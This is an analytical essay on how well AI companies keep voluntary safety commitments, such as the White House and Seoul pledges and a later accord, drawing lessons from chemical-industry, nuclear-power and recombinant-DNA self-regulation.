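By the end of 2024, companies that had signed the White House commitments had published evidence of keeping about half of what they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with a quotation from the original text. One indicator is whether the company runs external red-teaming, and another is whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, compared with about half expected from random guessing, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

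The average score was 53 per cent, or 16 indicators out of 30. OpenAI scored highest, with 25, and Apple lowest, with 4. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming that covered all the promised risks. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure is possible if none of the other five companies got full marks, as the paper also reports.

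Some of the scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on watermarking audio and images, but many of them got the points despite making no audio or image models. Meta got a point for protecting children because it had worked with child-safety charities, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Other scores are probably too low. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may guard its weights well but sensibly not say how. It may therefore have kept its word and still score zero, because the researchers found no public evidence. Wang and colleagues defend their method by arguing that companies that make public promises should be willing to show how they keep them.

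The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the others averaged 41 per cent, but the Forum's members are the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports, and they might have scored just as well without joining. The scores don't cover release decisions, which the commitments left to each company.

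### Who wrote a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each signatory was to publish a safety framework by a set date, the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. Ten of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* came from the original sixteen.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the agreement did not prompt them. Of the other thirteen original signatories, seven had published a framework or a draft by about the time of the Paris summit, which was the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published within about a week of the summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. xAI published only a draft, which applied to future models that it was not yet developing. It promised a revised version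 within three months but took six, and it released Grok 4 in the meantime.

The remaining six missed the deadline, and no government announced a penalty. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had not published a full framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, stopped collecting evidence for its company ratings.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

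Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanied its models. It called the release experimental, but within days it had opened the model to anyone with a free account. About three weeks after the launch, it published a short report that critics found thin and that did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. At the end of April, Google published a fuller version, disclosing that the model had crossed an early-warning level for hacking ability but not the danger threshold.

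In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

The signatories at Seoul promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments and to explain what part outsiders played in their risk assessments, but they set no deadline. Google could therefore reasonably claim that it had complied, though a month late. But a warning about hacking is most useful to the people who have to defend against it, and for that month millions of people could use the model while outsiders could not check Google's judgement. A rule that making a model available to the general public counts as a release, whatever the company calls it, would have settled most of the argument.

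### Company ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine developers on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the developers on evidence up to 3 June, using the US scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Grade | Score | Signed at Seoul? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
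| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes |

The seven companies that signed the Seoul commitments average 1.45 on the index, and the two that didn't average 0.67. But Mistral signed and came last, and part of the difference is built into the index, because keeping the commitments is one of its indicators. Customers can learn very little about how careful a company is from the fact that it signed.

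Four of the eight companies that the institute had also rated the previous winter received a lower grade, and only Meta received a higher one. The institute had since added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, which may explain part of the decline. Its reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause unilaterally. A company that weakens a promise and then keeps the weaker version will look compliant in any study that checks only current promises.

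The institute has to rely mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute does not publish their individual grades. It also has strong views. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement against building superintelligence for now, so a developer that disagrees with the statement loses credit even if its testing is excellent. Still, the institute's top four are all members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study, so the broad order probably doesn't depend on one organisation's opinions.

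### The first ten weeks of the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI have done the most so far to carry out the accord of September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the accord in announcing METR's new access, and adds that the company is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI named its four assessors in November.

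The accord deserves little credit for this. On 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing, Amodei had already promised to admit evaluators, and Altman had made a similar promise. Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on 18 September, also before the accord existed. The actions of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are a better test of the accord, since none of them had made such a prominent promise. According to Stan, all six signatories have agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, so none had missed the deadline as of early December.

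The government's side of the work has also barely begun. The administration's AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of risks from the president's science advisers. Stan adds that the director of national intelligence and the national cyber director are to run a working group on the accord. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has named an auditor by the new year. It will take much longer to judge whether the auditors find anything and whether a company ever changes a release because of it.

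### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has run a voluntary safety programme for about forty years. In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere, including careful ones. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the following year. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow codes on preventing pollution, running plants safely and talking to nearby residents, but they assessed their own progress and faced no real penalty for falling short.

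Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data for 1987 to 1996 from a federal register in which American plants must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than average, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

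Suppose members cut their emissions from 100 to 80 while similar companies outside the programme cut theirs from 100 to 70. The association could truthfully advertise a 20 per cent cut, and only a comparison with the outside companies would show that membership had not helped. The AI ratings include no such comparison.

King and Lenox's result is also a correlation. Companies chose whether to join, and those under pressure over their pollution had more reason to. Conscientious members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more fully. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the choice to join by using factors that make a company more likely to join, such as pressure from regulators. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.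 Their estimate depends on the assumption that those factors affected pollution only through membership.

The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents, estimating that membership cut them by about 69 per cent, or roughly three a year for every 100 plants. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas legal emissions do neither. If AI developers behave similarly, a voluntary standard may do more to prevent conspicuous accidents, such as a model hacking a stranger's computers, than to prevent harms that build up slowly and are hard to trace.

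### Do outside auditors make a difference?

The American chemical association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the 2000s, too late to affect these results on pollution. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) studied another programme that already had outside audits, the environmental management standard ISO 14001. It compared about 3,000 American plants and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. This suggests that audits help, but the two programmes differ in other ways, and cleaner companies may be keener to get certified.

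The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to hire an auditor each year and normally chose and paid their own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on 473 plants and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants responded by polluting less.

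Plants were randomly assigned to the new system, so the researchers could show that it caused the improvement, though not which part of it mattered most. The audits were also compulsory, and a regulator read them. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat used to. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in the answer, rightly asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors.

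### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators are the usual example of self-regulation that worked. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant soon joined. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that one more bad accident at any plant could close all of them.

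INPO sends a team of experienced people, many of them from other utilities, to spend about two weeks at each plant every year or two. They watch the staff work, discuss with the utility's chief executive the faults they find, and give the plant a grade. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the other chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it. The grades also affect what a utility pays to insure its plant.

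The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. But INPO was only one of several changes in that period. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Because every utility joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did. Rees gives a detailed and persuasive account of how the pressure worked, but he can't say how much of the improvement it caused.

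He also shows that peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its managers did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the board of the plant's utility, and the utility's top two executives soon left. The letter might have had little effect if the government had not already closed the plant.

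Even when inspectors and regulators both oversee a plant, they can miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had been eating into the lid of the reactor vessel for years and was almost through it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the 1970s biologists paused some of their own experiments, though no law required them to. Early in the decade they had learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until they understood the danger better. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments,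 and to keep putting off the most dangerous ones.

No biologist is known to have broken the pause. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed, but biologists had little reason to cheat. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on government grants. A scientist's main reward was publication, which would have revealed the breach. The pause also lasted only about seven months and didn't affect most research. An AI developer that breaks a pause can benefit without revealing the breach, by using the model internally or selling it without explaining how it was made.

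Cooperation became harder once money and competition were involved. From 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made safety guidelines a condition of its grants. The following year it emerged that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team was trying to isolate the gene for insulin, a potentially valuable drug, and knew that its competitors at Harvard were close. The researchers said they had misunderstood the DNA's status, and they destroyed the material and repeated the work.

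The dangers turned out to be much smaller than Berg had feared, and James Watson came to regret signing the letter. But a short pause does little harm if it proves unnecessary, which is a good argument for keeping pauses short.

### Which of these conditions does frontier AI have?

Four conditions come up repeatedly in these histories. The table covers INPO's first two decades and Responsible Care before it had outside certification.

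| | Few members | Shared reputation | Inspection | Credible threat of law | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | No, well over 100 | Yes | No | Some | Pollution fell more slowly than outside the programme, though accidents probably fell |
| INPO | About 55 | Yes | Yes, by peers | Yes, from an active regulator | Unplanned shutdowns fell sharply |
| DNA pause | Few laboratories | Yes | No, but publication would expose a breach | Some, mainly through grants | No known breach |
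| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Yes, in the United States | Partly | Just starting | Strong in some places | Public evidence for about half of the 2023 promises |

Three old cases cannot show which condition mattered. The nuclear power industry met nearly all the conditions at once, so inspection might have achieved little without the regulator. Responsible Care does suggest that a shared reputation is not enough on its own, because the Bhopal disaster had hurt the reputation of every chemical company.

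The frontier AI industry currently has few members. Six companies signed the accord, about a ninth as many as belonged to INPO in the 1980s. But the table of company ratings above includes four developers in China and France that did not sign, and any of them could publish the weights of a capable model.

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. The Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records, much as the Three Mile Island accident made every utility look at its own control rooms. But American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so one could help another without losing customers. Under federal law, all reactor owners may also have to contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any one reactor. AI developers have no such arrangement, and a developer may gain customers when a rival has an accident, at least until the public turns against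 the whole industry.

Inspection started out weak but is improving. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. OpenAI's November agreements give its assessors more freedom to publish. Under agreements of May 2026, government testers can also examine unreleased models, sometimes with reduced safeguards (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). But INPO inspected every plant regularly and on the same scale. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to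 spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years. That could pay for a great deal of inspection, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which is a potential conflict of interest.

The threat of law depends on where a developer operates. The European Commission can already order a model off the market. In the United States, the sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). At the federal level, NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord did not rule out regulation, but the task force did not discuss new rules at its first official meeting. The nuclear utilities faced a more certain threat, because they already had a federal regulator that could close a plant.
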